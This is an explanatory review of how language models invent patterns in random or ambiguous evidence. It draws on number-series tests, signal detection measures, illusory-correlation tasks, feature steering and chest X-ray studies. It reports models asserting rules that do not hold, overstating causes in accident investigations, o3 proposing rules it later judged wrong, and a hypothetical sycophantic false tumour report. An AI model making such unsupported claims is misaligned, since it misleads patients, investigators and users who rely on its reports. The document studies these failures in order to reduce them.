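# Training models to report the absence of a pattern rather than invent one

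## What counts as inventing a pattern?

Language models now read scans, search databases and analyse research data. Much of this work involves looking for something that may not be there, and when nothing is there, the models often report a finding anyway. In *The Idola Tribus of AI*, Ishikawa, Todo and colleagues (2025) gave several models the randomly generated series 2, 33, 9, 25, 51 and asked for its regularity in one sentence. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025, answered that the series alternates between adding 31 and subtracting 24. This rule fits the first two steps (2 + 31 = 33 and 33 − 24 = 9), but it gives 40 for the fourth number, which is actually 25.

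The request was worded as if a pattern existed, and the models answered "random" more often once the prompt allowed that answer. People make the same kind of mistake when they see meaningful connections between unrelated things, a tendency psychologists call apophenia.

### A claim that the evidence does not support

A false pattern claim is a statement that a pattern, finding, match or effect is present when the evidence given does not support it. This differs from a false fact about the world, such as a citation to a court case that never took place, which is what people usually mean when they say that a model "hallucinates". GPT-4.1 had all five numbers in front of it and asserted a relation among them that does not hold. Mai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models*, draw the line in the same place: hallucination concerns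 the truth of individual statements, while an illusory pattern is an unsupported relation among statements that may all be accurate. In one of their tasks a model reads 26 statements about one community of animals, 18 of them favourable, and 13 about another, 9 of them favourable. The proportions are identical. A reader who concludes that the first community behaves better has got every statement right and the relation wrong. They write the size of the error as a difference:

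error = E_M(S, r) − E_evid(S, r)

S is the evidence, r is a possible relation within it, E_M is the strength the model M attributes to r, and E_evid is the strength the evidence supports for r.

A pattern claim counts as invented if it goes beyond the evidence, even if it turns out to be true. *Not Until the Evidence Says So* (2026) tested models on investigations of the kind that follow aircraft accidents and vehicle defects, where official reports often end with "cause undetermined". Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash named the reference cause in 84% of cases. But 91% of its answers presented something as established when the evidence only suggested it, and it treated as solved 17 of the 41 cases that the official reports left open.

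A rule can also fit the data and still be unsupported. For the random series 86, 24, 59, 48, 32, OpenAI's o3 answered that the numbers in odd positions fall by 27 and those in even positions rise by 24. Every number fits, and Ishikawa and colleagues counted the answer as valid. But the rule has four adjustable parts (two starting values and two steps), which leaves only one of the five numbers to test it. A random number from 1 to 99 would pass that test about once in 99 tries, and a model that can draw on hundreds of kinds of rule will eventually find one that passes. The answer describes the five numbers correctly, but there is almost no evidence that it explains how the series arose or predicts what comes next.

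### "No pattern", "cannot tell" and "inconclusive"

A model gives a null report when it examines the evidence and reports that it found no pattern. This is a substantive answer, so it is wrong if the pattern is there. A model abstains when it gives no answer because the evidence is missing, unsuitable or too weak to decide.

Whether a null report or an abstention is right often depends on how much the evidence covers. *When Absence Is Evidence* (2026) instructed models to give a firm "no" only if the evidence covers everything the question asks about, and to answer "unknown" if it is partial, or complete but for a different person or period. For example, a name's absence from a full passenger list shows that the person was not booked, but its absence from one page of the list does not. In software, the search itself can also fail. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026), a method for specifying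 what business software agents may do, separates an empty match, where a lookup worked and found nothing, from a lookup error. An agent that reports "no outage" because it could not reach the monitoring data is giving a null report when it should have abstained.

Tests of abstention do not measure null reports. *AbstentionBench* (2025) is a large collection of questions, some of them unanswerable. Models abstained almost perfectly on one of its datasets and almost never on another. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026), which uses the collection, lists six reasons why a question may have no answer, including a missing premise, a false premise and a fact that nobody yet knows. Of its 8,220 prompts, 3,678 are unanswerable, and the rest are answerable so that a model can't score well by always declining. A question about a clear, complete scan of a healthy chest would be answerable,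 since the correct answer is "nothing abnormal", and a model could do well at abstaining without ever giving that answer.

"Inconclusive" is a technical term in forensic science and medicine, and it covers more than one of these categories. *How to make better forensic decisions* (Albright, 2022) describes four conclusions an examiner can reach when comparing the marks on a fired cartridge case with those from a suspect's gun, namely identification, elimination, inconclusive and unsuitable. "Unsuitable" means that the marks hold too little information to measure. "Inconclusive" means that the examiner compared the marks and their similarity fell between the lower threshold for elimination and the upper one for identification. *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies* (Stahlmann, Reitsma and Zapf, 2023) distinguishes two kinds of inconclusive result in diagnostic tests.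 An uninterpretable result, such as a blurred image, gives no usable measurement. An intermediate result lies between clearly positive and clearly negative, and may still shift the odds of disease somewhat. Both differ from a missing result, where nobody recorded anything. A model should abstain when the image is blurred, but it can report an intermediate result as long as it presents that result as neither a finding nor the absence of one.

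Forensic scientists disagree about how to score inconclusive answers. In *Inconclusive decisions and error rates in forensic science*, Swofford, Lund and colleagues (2024) hold that an examiner who answers "inconclusive" makes no claim about the source of a mark, so the answer is neither correct nor an error. They also point out that a method which always answered "inconclusive" would have an error rate of 0% but be useless. Dror and Scurich (2020) argued that an inconclusive answer should count as an error when the evidence was good enough to decide. Swofford and colleagues favour publishing how often each answer occurs for true matches and for true non-matches. This approach carries over well to language models, because readers can use those figures to tell whether a low error rate comes from skill or from constant abstention.

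### Ability and readiness to claim

Signal detection theory separates two reasons why an observer might report too many patterns. Suppose that each input yields some evidence for a pattern. Inputs with a real pattern yield more on average, but some yield less than some inputs without one. The observer reports a pattern whenever the evidence passes a threshold, called the criterion. The hit rate is the share of inputs with a real pattern on which the observer reports it. The false-claim rate is the share of null inputs, which contain no pattern, on which the observer reports one anyway. Lowering the criterion raises both rates.

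Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, give the standard formulas, in which the false-claim rate goes by its older name, the false-alarm rate:

d' = z(hit rate) − z(false-claim rate)

c = −½[z(hit rate) + z(false-claim rate)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. The first quantity, d' ("d-prime"), measures discrimination, which is how far apart the two groups of inputs lie for this observer, in units of their spread. When d' is zero, the observer cannot tell the groups apart. The second quantity, c, gives the position of the criterion relative to the midpoint between the groups. It is negative for an observer who readily claims a pattern and positive for one who is reluctant to. Signal detection researchers call d' "sensitivity", but "discrimination" is less ambiguous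 because doctors use "sensitivity" for the hit rate.

A model with a hit rate of 90% and a false-claim rate of 50% has d' = 1.28 − 0 = 1.28 and c = −0.64. A second model, with rates of 70% and 22%, has d' = 0.52 + 0.77, or about 1.30, and c = 0.12. The two discriminate almost equally well, but the first claims patterns more readily. If it required as much evidence as the second before making a claim, its rates would also drop to about 70% and 22%. On a test with equal numbers of real patterns and null inputs, the first model scores 70% and the second 74%, so plain accuracy makes the second look like the better detector.

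Dong and colleagues found a similar pair on a test of when a model should call an external tool. Gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini reached balanced accuracies of 0.65 and 0.64, but they need opposite corrections, because Gemma rarely called the tool even when it should have, while Phi called it on most examples, whether or not it was needed.

A lower false-claim rate can also come from real skill. Robson, Searston and colleagues (2024), in *A guide to measuring expert performance in forensic pattern matching*, showed difficult pairs of fingerprints to 44 examiners and 44 untrained novices. The examiners had a hit rate of 77% and the novices 70%, but the examiners declared a false match on 12% of the non-matching pairs and the novices on 52%. Those rates give a d' of about 1.9 for the examiners and 0.5 for the novices. The examiners were also more cautious, but caution alone could not have produced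 the gap.

A model's criterion can change with its prompt. *Represented but misread* (2026) altered prompts in ways meant to change response bias. In the 14 comparisons where neither condition had reached a ceiling or floor, the criterion shifted reliably every time, while d' did so only three times. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) reports the same tendency for decisions to refuse unsafe requests. A false-claim rate therefore describes a model under a particular prompt.

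Moving the criterion reduces one error but increases the other. *ClinDet-Bench* (2026) gave models clinical cases with information missing. Some cases could not be decided without it, while in others the known facts were enough to decide, whatever the missing ones turned out to be. Models judged too early in the first group and abstained needlessly in the second. Across models and prompts, less of one error went with more of the other. *ClinDet-Bench* calls this trade-off inevitable, which seems too strong, because it holds only while a model's ability to tell the two groups apart stays fixed. A model that was better at telling them apart could reduce both errors.

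The formulas also assume that evidence varies equally whether or not a pattern is present. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) tested three small models on factual questions and found unequal spread in all 42 conditions, so a d' calculated from a single pair of rates is best treated as an approximation.

### When real findings are rare

The reliability of a reported pattern also depends on the base rate, the share of inputs that contain a pattern. Suppose a model with a hit rate of 90% and a false-claim rate of 20% reads 1,000 scans, 50 of which are abnormal.

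| | 50 abnormal scans | 950 normal scans | All scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model reports a finding | 45 | 190 | 235 |
| Model reports nothing abnormal | 5 | 760 | 765 |

Only 45 of the 235 reported findings are real, about 19%, even though this model's d' of 2.1 is far better than that of the pair above. If half of the scans were abnormal, the same two rates would give 450 true findings and 100 false ones, so 82% would be real. A test set with many abnormal scans can therefore make a model look far more trustworthy than it would be in a screening clinic. Accuracy is also misleading when few scans are abnormal. A model that called all 1,000 scans normal would be right 95% of the time but would miss everyone who was ill.

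### Significance, calibration and sycophancy

In data analysis, the usual measure of evidence is the p-value. The American Statistical Association defined it in 2016 as the probability, under a specified statistical model, of a summary of the data at least as extreme as the one observed. The model usually assumes that there is no effect. A p-value is not the probability that the hypothesis is true, which also depends on the base rate. Researchers call a result statistically significant when its p-value falls below a threshold, often 0.05 by custom. At that threshold, a single correct test will still declare an effect about 5% of the time when there is none. A p-value above the threshold may mean that there is no effect worth finding or that the sample was too small to show it, and only the first justifies a null report.

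A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often its statements are true. Of the findings it gives with 80% confidence, 80% are real. Cacioli stresses that calibration doesn't guarantee discrimination. A model that gave every one of the 1,000 scans a 5% chance of being abnormal would be perfectly calibrated but useless for telling sick patients from healthy ones.

Sycophancy is shifting an answer toward what the user believes or wants without new evidence. A model reading a scan should weigh a doctor's comment that the patient has been coughing blood, because that is evidence. The comment "I'm sure there's a tumour" may not be, and if the model then reports a tumour on a clear scan, it has made a false pattern claim to please the doctor.

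### How training enters

Developers first train a language model to predict the next piece of text in an enormous body of writing. *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (2025) argues that this teaches the model the forms of explanation as well as facts, for instance that "because" introduces a reason and that answers to scientific questions take a certain form. If so, asking a model for the rule behind a series may lead it to write something that reads like a rule, whether or not the series has one. This is a plausible but untested explanation of the GPT-4.1 answer.

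In the next stage, post-training, developers show the model examples of good answers and then reward some of its own answers over others, based on human preferences or automatic checks. Post-training can change how a model weighs evidence it already has. When *Represented but misread* stated a base rate in the prompt, models trained only to predict text adjusted their answers too little. The post-trained versions of two of them, Gemma 3 4B and OLMo 2, adjusted too much, by an amount that depended on the wording.

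## Do people and language models see patterns in random data?

The German psychiatrist Klaus Conrad coined the word "apophenia" in 1958, in a book on the beginnings of schizophrenia. He used it to mean seeing connections unprompted and feeling that they have some abnormal significance. *Do delusions have and give meaning?*, a study of how delusions form, describes the stages in Conrad's account. The patient first feels suspense, like an actor's tension before going on stage, and then comes to feel that events are directed at him. In the next stage, apophany, a meaning comes to him as a sudden revelation and relieves his dread.

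Psychologists have since applied the word "apophenia" to healthy people too. *The neuromodulator of exploration*, a theory of dopamine's role in personality, treats it as a trait that everyone has to some degree. The theory links the trait to the useful ability to notice which things tend to occur together, an ability that can also lead people to read too much into coincidence and noise. In *Connecting the dots*, Van Prooijen, Douglas and De Inocencio (2018) showed people Jackson Pollock's chaotic paintings. Those who saw patterns in them were more inclined to believe in existing conspiracy theories, with a moderate correlation of 0.36.

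### Illusory correlation

In 1967 the psychologist Loren Chapman showed people a series of word pairs, arranged so that each word on the left appeared equally often with each word on the right. Participants still reported that "bacon" had appeared with "eggs" more often than with the other words. They also overestimated how often the two longest words had appeared together, although those words had only their length in common. Chapman called the effect illusory correlation.

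Loren Chapman thought illusory correlation mattered most in clinical work. *Illusory Correlation* (2021), an encyclopedia entry, describes his and Jean Chapman's study of the Draw-a-Person test, in which a patient draws a man, a woman and themselves, and a psychologist examines the drawings for signs of personality and illness. The Chapmans asked clinicians which signs went with which symptoms. Many gave the same answers, for example that suspicious patients draw unusual eyes, although research on the test had found little support for such signs. The Chapmans then gave students a set of drawings and symptoms that were unrelated, and the students reported seeing much the same signs. Clinical experience may therefore have added little. The link between suspicion and eyes was already familiar from ordinary language, and both groups mistook it for something they had observed.

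In 1976, David Hamilton and Robert Gifford designed a task in which participants had no familiar link to draw on. Participants read 39 statements about members of two groups: 18 good acts and 8 bad ones for group A, and 9 good and 4 bad for group B. Both groups had the same ratio of good to bad acts, which Mai and colleagues later used too. Participants attributed too many of the bad acts to group B and rated its members less favourably. Hamilton and Gifford proposed that the combination was memorable because bad acts and members of group B were both rare. When they made good acts rare instead in a second experiment, participants preferred group B.

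A later theory, which Mai and colleagues adopt for language models, predicts the same preference for a different reason. If most statements concern group A and most acts are good, an observer may associate A with good acts because both are frequent. A choice between the groups cannot distinguish these explanations, since favouring A and disfavouring B produce the same choice.

### Does losing control make people see more?

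In *Lacking control increases illusory pattern perception*, Whitson and Galinsky (2008) proposed that people look for patterns to restore a sense of order. In some of their six experiments, participants first recalled either an event they had controlled or one they had not. Those who lacked control saw more images in visual noise, formed more false correlations from stock-market information and perceived more conspiracies. The effect was weaker after participants did an exercise that affirmed their sense of self, which fits the idea that a psychological need drives it.

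The result has not replicated well. Van Elk and Lodder (2018), in *Experimental manipulations of control do not increase illusory pattern perception*, ran seven experiments on magical thinking, conspiracy beliefs, paranormal beliefs and the detection of intentional agents. Overall, they found that manipulating control had no effect, and their Bayesian analysis gave positive support for the null hypothesis. They also reran an earlier meta-analysis and found strong evidence that studies with positive results had been more likely to be published (publication bias).

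Bukowski, Potoczek and colleagues (2024), in *What do we manipulate when reminding people of (not) having control?*, list further failed replications but note that most changed either the procedure or the outcome. They also doubt that the recall exercise changes only a person's sense of control, because memories of having and of lacking control differed in emotional tone and in the area of life they came from. In one set of studies, the researchers had to drop the words "any" and "complete" from the instructions because many earlier participants had said that nobody ever has complete control or none at all. The failed replications therefore leave open whether a real loss of control has an effect, and they don't bear on the separate finding that people see illusory patterns in the first place.

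### A lenient criterion, and when it pays

One view is that apophenia, or seeing patterns in random data, reflects a low threshold for reporting a pattern rather than a poor ability to tell patterns from noise. Müller and Hartmann (2023) tested this view in *Linking paranormal and conspiracy beliefs to illusory pattern perception*. They had 723 people each judge 200 noisy images. Some of the images contained a hidden face for half of the participants and a hidden house for the other half, and the rest were pure noise.

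People with stronger paranormal beliefs had a more lenient criterion for saying they saw an image, but the effect was small. The study estimates that an increase of one standard deviation in belief would raise a false-claim rate of 22% to about 24%. Leniency doesn't fully explain the results, because a lower criterion should also produce fewer misses, and believers missed about as many real images as everyone else. They were also slightly worse at telling images from noise, and more confident than other people when they saw something that wasn't there.

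What people expected mattered more than what they believed. Müller and Hartmann told participants how many images to expect. The false-claim rate was 15% when a quarter of the images contained something, 22% when half did and 26% when three quarters did. Adjusting in this way is sensible. An observer who wants to keep the average cost of errors low should report a pattern whenever

P(evidence | pattern) / P(evidence | no pattern) > [(1 − p) / p] × [cost of a false claim / cost of a miss]

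Here p is the base rate. The left side is the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable the evidence is if the pattern is there. Suppose one in 100 rustles in the grass comes from a predator, and ignoring a predator is 1,000 times as harmful as running from the wind. The right side is then 99 × 1/1,000, or about 0.1. An animal should run even from a rustle that is nine times more typical of wind than of a predator. It will often run when there is no predator, but it will do better than an animal that waits for good evidence. Evolutionary psychologists call this error management and offer it as one reason apophenia is so common.

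The same rule gives the best criterion for the people in the noise experiment. If both errors are equally bad, the right side is 3 when a quarter of the images contain something and 1/3 when three quarters do. The best criterion, c, is the logarithm of that number divided by d', which measures discrimination. At the study's average d' of 1.57, c should be 0.70 in the first case and −0.70 in the second. The participants averaged 0.15 and −0.13, so they moved in the right direction but only about a fifth of the way.

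How readily a language model should report a pattern depends on what its user will do with the answer. A scientist who can check each suggestion in a minute may want a model that reports every faint regularity, but one who will spend a year following up a suggestion needs a model that reports only patterns with strong evidence.

### The hot hand

Psychologists have also said that people were seeing a false pattern when the pattern may have been real. Basketball players and fans believe in the "hot hand", the idea that a player who has just scored several times is more likely to score again. In 1985 Thomas Gilovich, Robert Vallone and Amos Tversky compared players' success after runs of hits with their success after runs of misses. They found little difference and concluded that the hot hand was an illusion. The hot hand became a standard example of how people misread random sequences.

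In 2018 the economists Joshua Miller and Adam Sanjurjo found a bias in this comparison that appears even in three tosses of a fair coin. To see it, one can calculate, for each possible sequence, the share of heads among the tosses that come right after a head.

| Sequence | Tosses that follow a head | Share that are heads |
|---|---|---|
| HHH | 2 | 100% |
| HHT | 2 | 50% |
| HTH | 1 | 0% |
| HTT | 1 | 0% |
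| THH | 1 | 100% |
| THT | 1 | 0% |
| TTH, TTT | 0 | none to count |

The average of the six shares is 5/12, or about 42%, although the coin is fair. Four of the eight tosses that follow a head are heads, but averaging by sequence gives HHH and THH the same weight, even though HHH contains two of these tosses and THH only one.

The bias is smaller in longer sequences and larger for longer runs. A player who takes 100 shots and makes half of them at random has an expected success rate of about 46% after three hits in a row and 54% after three misses, so the player should seem to do eight percentage points worse after hits. The players in the 1985 shooting experiment did a few points better after hits, which Gilovich and colleagues had read as almost no effect. Miller and Sanjurjo concluded that these data had contained a hot hand. Fans may still exaggerate it, but they were not inventing it.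 The original researchers were wrong about what patternless data would look like, and anyone testing whether a model invents patterns could make the same mistake.

### Rules for random numbers

Ishikawa and colleagues took their title from Francis Bacon, who wrote in 1620 that people tend to suppose more order in the world than they find. He called this one of the "idols of the tribe", errors that all people share. To test whether language models make the same error, the researchers made 724 number series in eight categories and gave five models the first five numbers of each. The models were GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini from OpenAI, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Meta's Llama 3.3. In the three "quasi" categories, one number is off by 1.

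The first prompt asked only for the regularity. The second also allowed the model to answer "random" if it found no significant regularity. The table gives the average success of the five models.

| Category | Series | Example | First prompt | "Random" allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 81 | 8, 9, 10, 11, 12 | 100% | 100% |
| Geometric | 81 | 3, −6, 12, −24, 48 | 98.8% | 99.8% |
| Difference (steps grow evenly) | 100 | 4, 7, 11, 16, 22 | 85.4% | 88.4% |
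| Quasi-arithmetic | 81 | 8, 10, 10, 11, 12 | 41.7% | 53.8% |
| Quasi-geometric | 81 | 3, −6, 11, −24, 48 | 34.1% | 44.7% |
| Quasi-difference | 100 | 4, 8, 11, 16, 22 | 41.8% | 51.8% |
| Random but increasing | 100 | 17, 25, 33, 43, 50 | 35.4% | 56.4% |
| Random | 100 | 54, 1, 78, 7, 49 | 26.8% | 78.0% |

An answer counted as a success if it did not contradict the five numbers. In the last five categories, "random" also counted. The o3 model graded all the answers, and its grading seems good enough for averages like these. On 21 answers that the researchers had also graded, o3 disagreed with them only once about whether an answer was acceptable.

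The 26.8% for random series combines two kinds of answer. On average, the models called 12.8% of these series random and proposed a rule that happened to fit for another 14%. Only the first kind is a null report, so the following rates for the 100 random series count every proposed rule as a false pattern claim, whether or not it fits.

| Model | False-claim rate, first prompt | False-claim rate, "random" allowed |
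|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 95% | 17% |
| o3 | 72% | 13% |
| o4-mini | 86% | 7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 83% | 70% |
| Llama 3.3 | 100% | 14% |

The extra sentence removed most of the false claims from four of the five models. Much of the 87% average false-claim rate under the first prompt therefore reflects how models respond to a leading question. Llama never called a random series random until the prompt offered that answer, and then did so 86% of the time. Llama and the other three must already have had some ability to tell random series from regular ones, which the first prompt did little to elicit. Gemini, the exception, still proposed a rule for 70 of the 100 series, and o3 accepted none of those rules.

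When the models were allowed to answer "random", their success on the clear series stayed level or rose slightly. The results on the quasi-ordered series are less reassuring. o4-mini called 59% of the quasi-difference series random and o3 called 33% random, up from zero in both cases. The scoring counts these answers as successes, but they miss a real pattern. A series such as 4, 8, 11, 16, 22 follows a simple rule with one exception, and someone checking a column of figures for errors would want to know both the rule and the exception. Calling an increasing series random also misses a pattern, because five random numbers have only a 1 in 120 chance of being in rising order.

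o3 was both tested and used as a judge. As judge, it accepted only 52 of its own 100 answers on the random series, including 28 that said the series was random. The other 72 answers proposed rules, and o3 rejected 48 of them. Ishikawa and colleagues infer that o3 asserted rules that it recognised as wrong. The evidence supports a weaker claim, that o3 could evidently detect most of its failures when asked to. When grading, o3 was told how the series had been generated and only had to check a rule, and it may not have made that check while composing its answer. Having a model test its rule against all five numbers before it answers should therefore help. o3 and o4-mini tried rules involving atomic numbers, tarot cards, telephone country codes and the Bible, and such a wide search needs a strict check at the end.

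### What "no pattern" can mean for five numbers

A strict check that a rule fits is still not enough. A polynomial of degree four can pass through any five points, so every series in the study has an exact formula. For 2, 33, 9, 25, 51, the formula's next value follows from repeatedly taking differences:

- series: 2, 33, 9, 25, 51
- first differences: 31, −24, 16, 26
- second differences: −55, 40, 10
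- third differences: 95, −30
- fourth difference: −125

A polynomial of degree four has a constant fourth difference, which here is −125. The next third difference is therefore −155, the next second difference is −145 and the next first difference is −119, so the sixth number is 51 − 119 = −68.

Gemini found another rule for the same series. The first two numbers are 2 and 33, and from the third on, the nth number is (2n − 3)², plus 2 if n is odd and at least 5. This gives 9, 25 and 51, and then 81. The researchers accepted it as a correct explanation. Both rules fit all five numbers, but one continues with −68 and the other with 81, and a third rule could give any other sixth number.

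"No pattern" therefore has to mean that no rule describing the data is much simpler than the data itself. Information theory can measure simplicity in bits, the yes-or-no choices needed to write something down. Five arbitrary numbers from 1 to 99 take about 33 bits. Identifying one of the study's 81 arithmetic series takes a little over 6 bits, plus a few more to state that the series is arithmetic, so the rule is far shorter than the numbers. The degree-four polynomial has five coefficients, so it saves nothing. Writing down Gemini's rule requires the 2 and the 33, the formula, and an exception just to turn 49 into 51, so it saves little or nothing.

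Counting bits also limits how often a good rule can arise by luck. Because there are few short descriptions, at most about one random series in 1,000 has a description that saves 10 bits under any fixed way of writing rules down. This limit no longer applies if a person or model changes the way of writing rules after seeing the numbers, for example by using tarot for one series and atomic numbers for the next.

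By this standard, the study's test of success is too generous. For 4, 13, 22, 32, 40, Gemini answered that each number adds an amount from a repeating four-step cycle, and the researchers marked this correct. Any five numbers fit that description, because there are exactly four steps between them. The test can also be too strict. o3 described 1, 9, 17, 25, 32 as a series that goes up by eight each time, which counted as a failure. Yet this answer is closer than Gemini's to what a reader would want to know, and mentioning the final 32 as an exception would have made it right. The ranking of prompts and models probably holds despite these problems. The false-claim rates are not affected by how well an answer fits the numbers, since they depend only on whether the model said "random".

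### Two communities, two companies and a suspicious email

Mai and colleagues adapted tasks from human experiments, including those of Whitson and Galinsky, and tested nine models and about 100 people per task. The community task is Hamilton and Gifford's with animals as the characters, and participants choose a teammate from one of the two communities. In the investment task, they choose between a company with 16 favourable and 8 unfavourable reports and one with 8 favourable and 4 unfavourable. The third task describes two coincidences. In one, emails between your boss and a coworker surge the day before you are refused a promotion. In the other, the families of three rival builders all visit the same guest house, all three firms later raise their prices, and your shares in one of them do well. Participants rate how likely a connection is from 1 to 7, where 4 means "uncertain".

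| | Chose smaller community | Chose smaller company | Mean connection rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 46% | 40% | 4.34 |
| GPT-3.5 | 4% | 6% | 4.44 |
| GPT-4o | 5% | 21% | 5.89 |
| GPT-5 | 13% | 9% | 5.54 |
| GPT-5.2 | 12% | 43% | 6.24 |
| Llama 3 8B | 17% | 48% | 5.94 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 28% | 37% | 4.14 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 11% | 66% | 5.12 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 32% | 30% | 4.58 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 17% | 23% | 6.46 |

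Mai and colleagues take 50% as the unbiased result for the choices and 4 as the unbiased rating. By that standard, every model was biased towards the larger community, while people were close to neutral on that choice. Most models were also biased towards the larger company. All but one of the models rated the coincidences as more connected than people did. Asking the models to think step by step reduced the gap with people but did not close it.

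However, participants were stating a preference for a teammate, not making a claim about the evidence. The prompt told them that there was no right or wrong answer. It offered no way to say that the groups were equally good, and Mai and colleagues excluded refusals to choose. The exclusions hardly matter, because they never removed more than 10 of a model's 100 answers on a task. The forced choice is a larger problem, because a model that rated the bigger community only slightly better, or always broke ties in its favour, could choose it every time. The percentages therefore show how consistent a preference is but not how strong.

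A preference for the larger group can also be rational. Suppose a chooser initially treats every possible proportion of good acts in a community as equally likely. After seeing g good acts out of n, the chooser's best estimate of the chance that the next act is good is (g + 1)/(n + 2). This is 19/28, or 0.679, for the larger community and 10/15, or 0.667, for the smaller one. The estimate for the larger community is slightly higher. It is also more certain, which should appeal to a cautious investor.

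The study's control experiments, run on four of the models, help to test this defence. In one, the larger community had the lower proportion of good acts, 16 of 24 against 9 of 13. The formula gives 0.654 for the larger community and 0.667 for the smaller, but the four models chose the smaller only 22% to 35% of the time. A more sceptical chooser, who began with the equivalent of three good and three bad acts in mind for each community, could still defend choosing the larger one, which would then lead by 0.633 to 0.632.

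Two of the experiments, taken together, more strongly suggest that GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 treat the amount of evidence as a sign of merit. When both communities had 13 statements but one had 9 good acts and the other 7, GPT-4o chose the better community 70% of the time. When the proportions were equal but one community had twice as many statements, it chose the larger one 95% of the time. The corresponding figures for GPT-5.2 were 71% and 88%. The formula above gives a difference between the communities of 13 percentage points in the first experiment and about one in the second. A rational chooser should therefore respond much more to the difference in quality, but both models responded more to the difference in volume. Some of GPT-4o's preference may come from the characters themselves, because it still chose the originally larger group 63% of the time when the researchers cut both groups to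 the same size.

The models' explanations support the same conclusion. The models sometimes wrote that one group was better because it had more positive statements. In 48% of Llama's explanations and 42% of Gemma's, they cited an overall impression instead. The first kind of explanation is a false pattern claim in the full sense, regardless of how one judges the choice itself.

In the coincidence task, 4 may not be the right answer. Someone investigating a cartel would look for cases like three competitors visiting the same place shortly before their prices rise together, so a rating of 5 ("somewhat likely") seems defensible. The models also responded to evidence. When Mai and colleagues changed the order of events so that the promotion decision came before the emails and the price decisions came before the visits, four models' ratings fell to about 2.6. When records showed that the coworker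 had influenced the decision and that the builders had agreed on prices, the ratings rose to between 6.6 and 7.0. But GPT-5.2 gave the ambiguous originals 6.24, much closer to its rating for documented collusion than to "uncertain". Across ten scenarios, including eight new ones on subjects such as scholarships and restaurant inspections, it averaged 6.17, which is too high even if 5 is the fair answer.

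### Looking inside the models

Mai and colleagues then used sparse autoencoders to look for the source of these answers in three of the smaller open models. A sparse autoencoder is a second neural network that represents a model's internal activity as a combination of a few "features" from a large set. Researchers label each feature by looking at the words that activate it most. In this study, GPT-4o suggested labels, and two experts using these as a reference agreed on 84% of them.

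The researchers compared each model's activity on the original prompt with its activity after a reminder. For the community and investment tasks, they reminded the model to count positive and negative statements and compare proportions. For the coincidence task, they reminded it to consider alternative explanations and be cautious. On the community task, the reminder raised the share of choices for the smaller group from 17% to 25% in Llama, from 28% to 50% in DeepSeek and from 11% to 24% in Gemma. Features for negative behaviour became 9% to 17% more active. On the coincidence task, ratings fell by 17% to 26%, features for analytical reasoning became more active and features for details of the story became less active.

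Mai and colleagues interpret this as a shift of attention from frequent good behaviour to rarer bad behaviour, and from surface detail to analysis. A simpler possibility is that the features respond to the wording of the reminders, whether or not the model reasons differently. The community reminder contains words such as "harmful", "careless" and "irresponsible", and the coincidence reminder mentions weighing evidence. A control reminder of similar length had smaller or inconsistent effects, but it lacked those words, so it does not rule out this explanation. Mai and colleagues also observe that features for good behaviour were more than twice as active as those for bad behaviour under the original prompt. The community task contains 27 good acts and 12 bad ones, a ratio of 2.25, so an unbiased model might show the same difference.

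A stronger test, called steering, is to change the features directly and see whether the answers change. The researchers took the ten features that had changed most after the reminder and pushed the model's internal activity in the same direction while it wrote its answer.

| Model | Smaller community, before → after | Connection rating, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 17% → 35% | 5.94 → 4.48 |
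| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 28% → 57% | 4.14 → 3.80 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 11% → 32% | 5.12 → 4.04 |

On the community task these effects were larger than the reminder's, and the quality of the answers changed by only about 5%. But when the researchers steered Llama with ten randomly chosen features, the share for the smaller community still rose to 29%, two thirds of the improvement from the selected features. The connection rating fell to 5.31, over 40% of the selected features' improvement. Reversing the direction of the selected features left both measures almost unchanged (19% and 5.98) and made many answers unusable, though it should have made the bias worse if those features controlled it in a simple way. Steering in an arbitrary direction that matched no particular feature had almost no effect, so disturbing the model does not by itself explain the result. The selected features probably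 contribute something, but much of the effect is not specific to them.

The community result is also hard to interpret because a model that ignored the statements would score the target of 50%. Evidence that steering improves judgement would also need to show that the steered model still chooses the better group when one really is better.

The newest model in either study is GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025, so these rates don't describe the leading models of late 2026. Among the OpenAI models that Mai and colleagues tested, the problem showed no sign of disappearing by itself. From GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2, the share of choices for the smaller community rose only from 4% to 12%, and the connection rating rose from 4.44 to 6.24. In the more recent accident investigations in *Not Until the Evidence Says So*, Gemini 3.8 Flash overstated its evidence, but that is a different kind of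 task.

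## What do medical image models report when the scan is normal?

Most people who have a screening scan are healthy, so screening naturally produces many images with no disease to find. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* (Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 1% to 20% of chest X-rays show disease. For the rest, the correct report is that no disease is visible.

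A false finding can hurt a healthy person. If a report wrongly mentions a pneumothorax, which is air trapped between the lung and the chest wall, a doctor may insert a chest tube that the patient does not need. *Hallucination in Medical Imaging AI* (2026), a review, says that AI findings are also used in decisions about biopsies, cancer staging and treatment. Missed findings matter just as much, because an untreated pneumothorax can kill within hours.

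### Six models and 153 normal X-rays

Wang and Li (2026), in *HalluCXR*, tested six models on 856 chest X-rays from one hospital. Software had labelled each image for twelve kinds of abnormality, using the radiologists' original reports. The software found none in the reports for 153 images, which Wang and Li treated as normal.

Each model received three requests per image: to describe all visible findings, to say whether a named finding was present, and to give a differential diagnosis (a list of conditions that might explain what the image shows). Five of the models write free text. The sixth, BiomedCLIP, measures how closely an image matches each label on a fixed list and reports the labels that match well enough.

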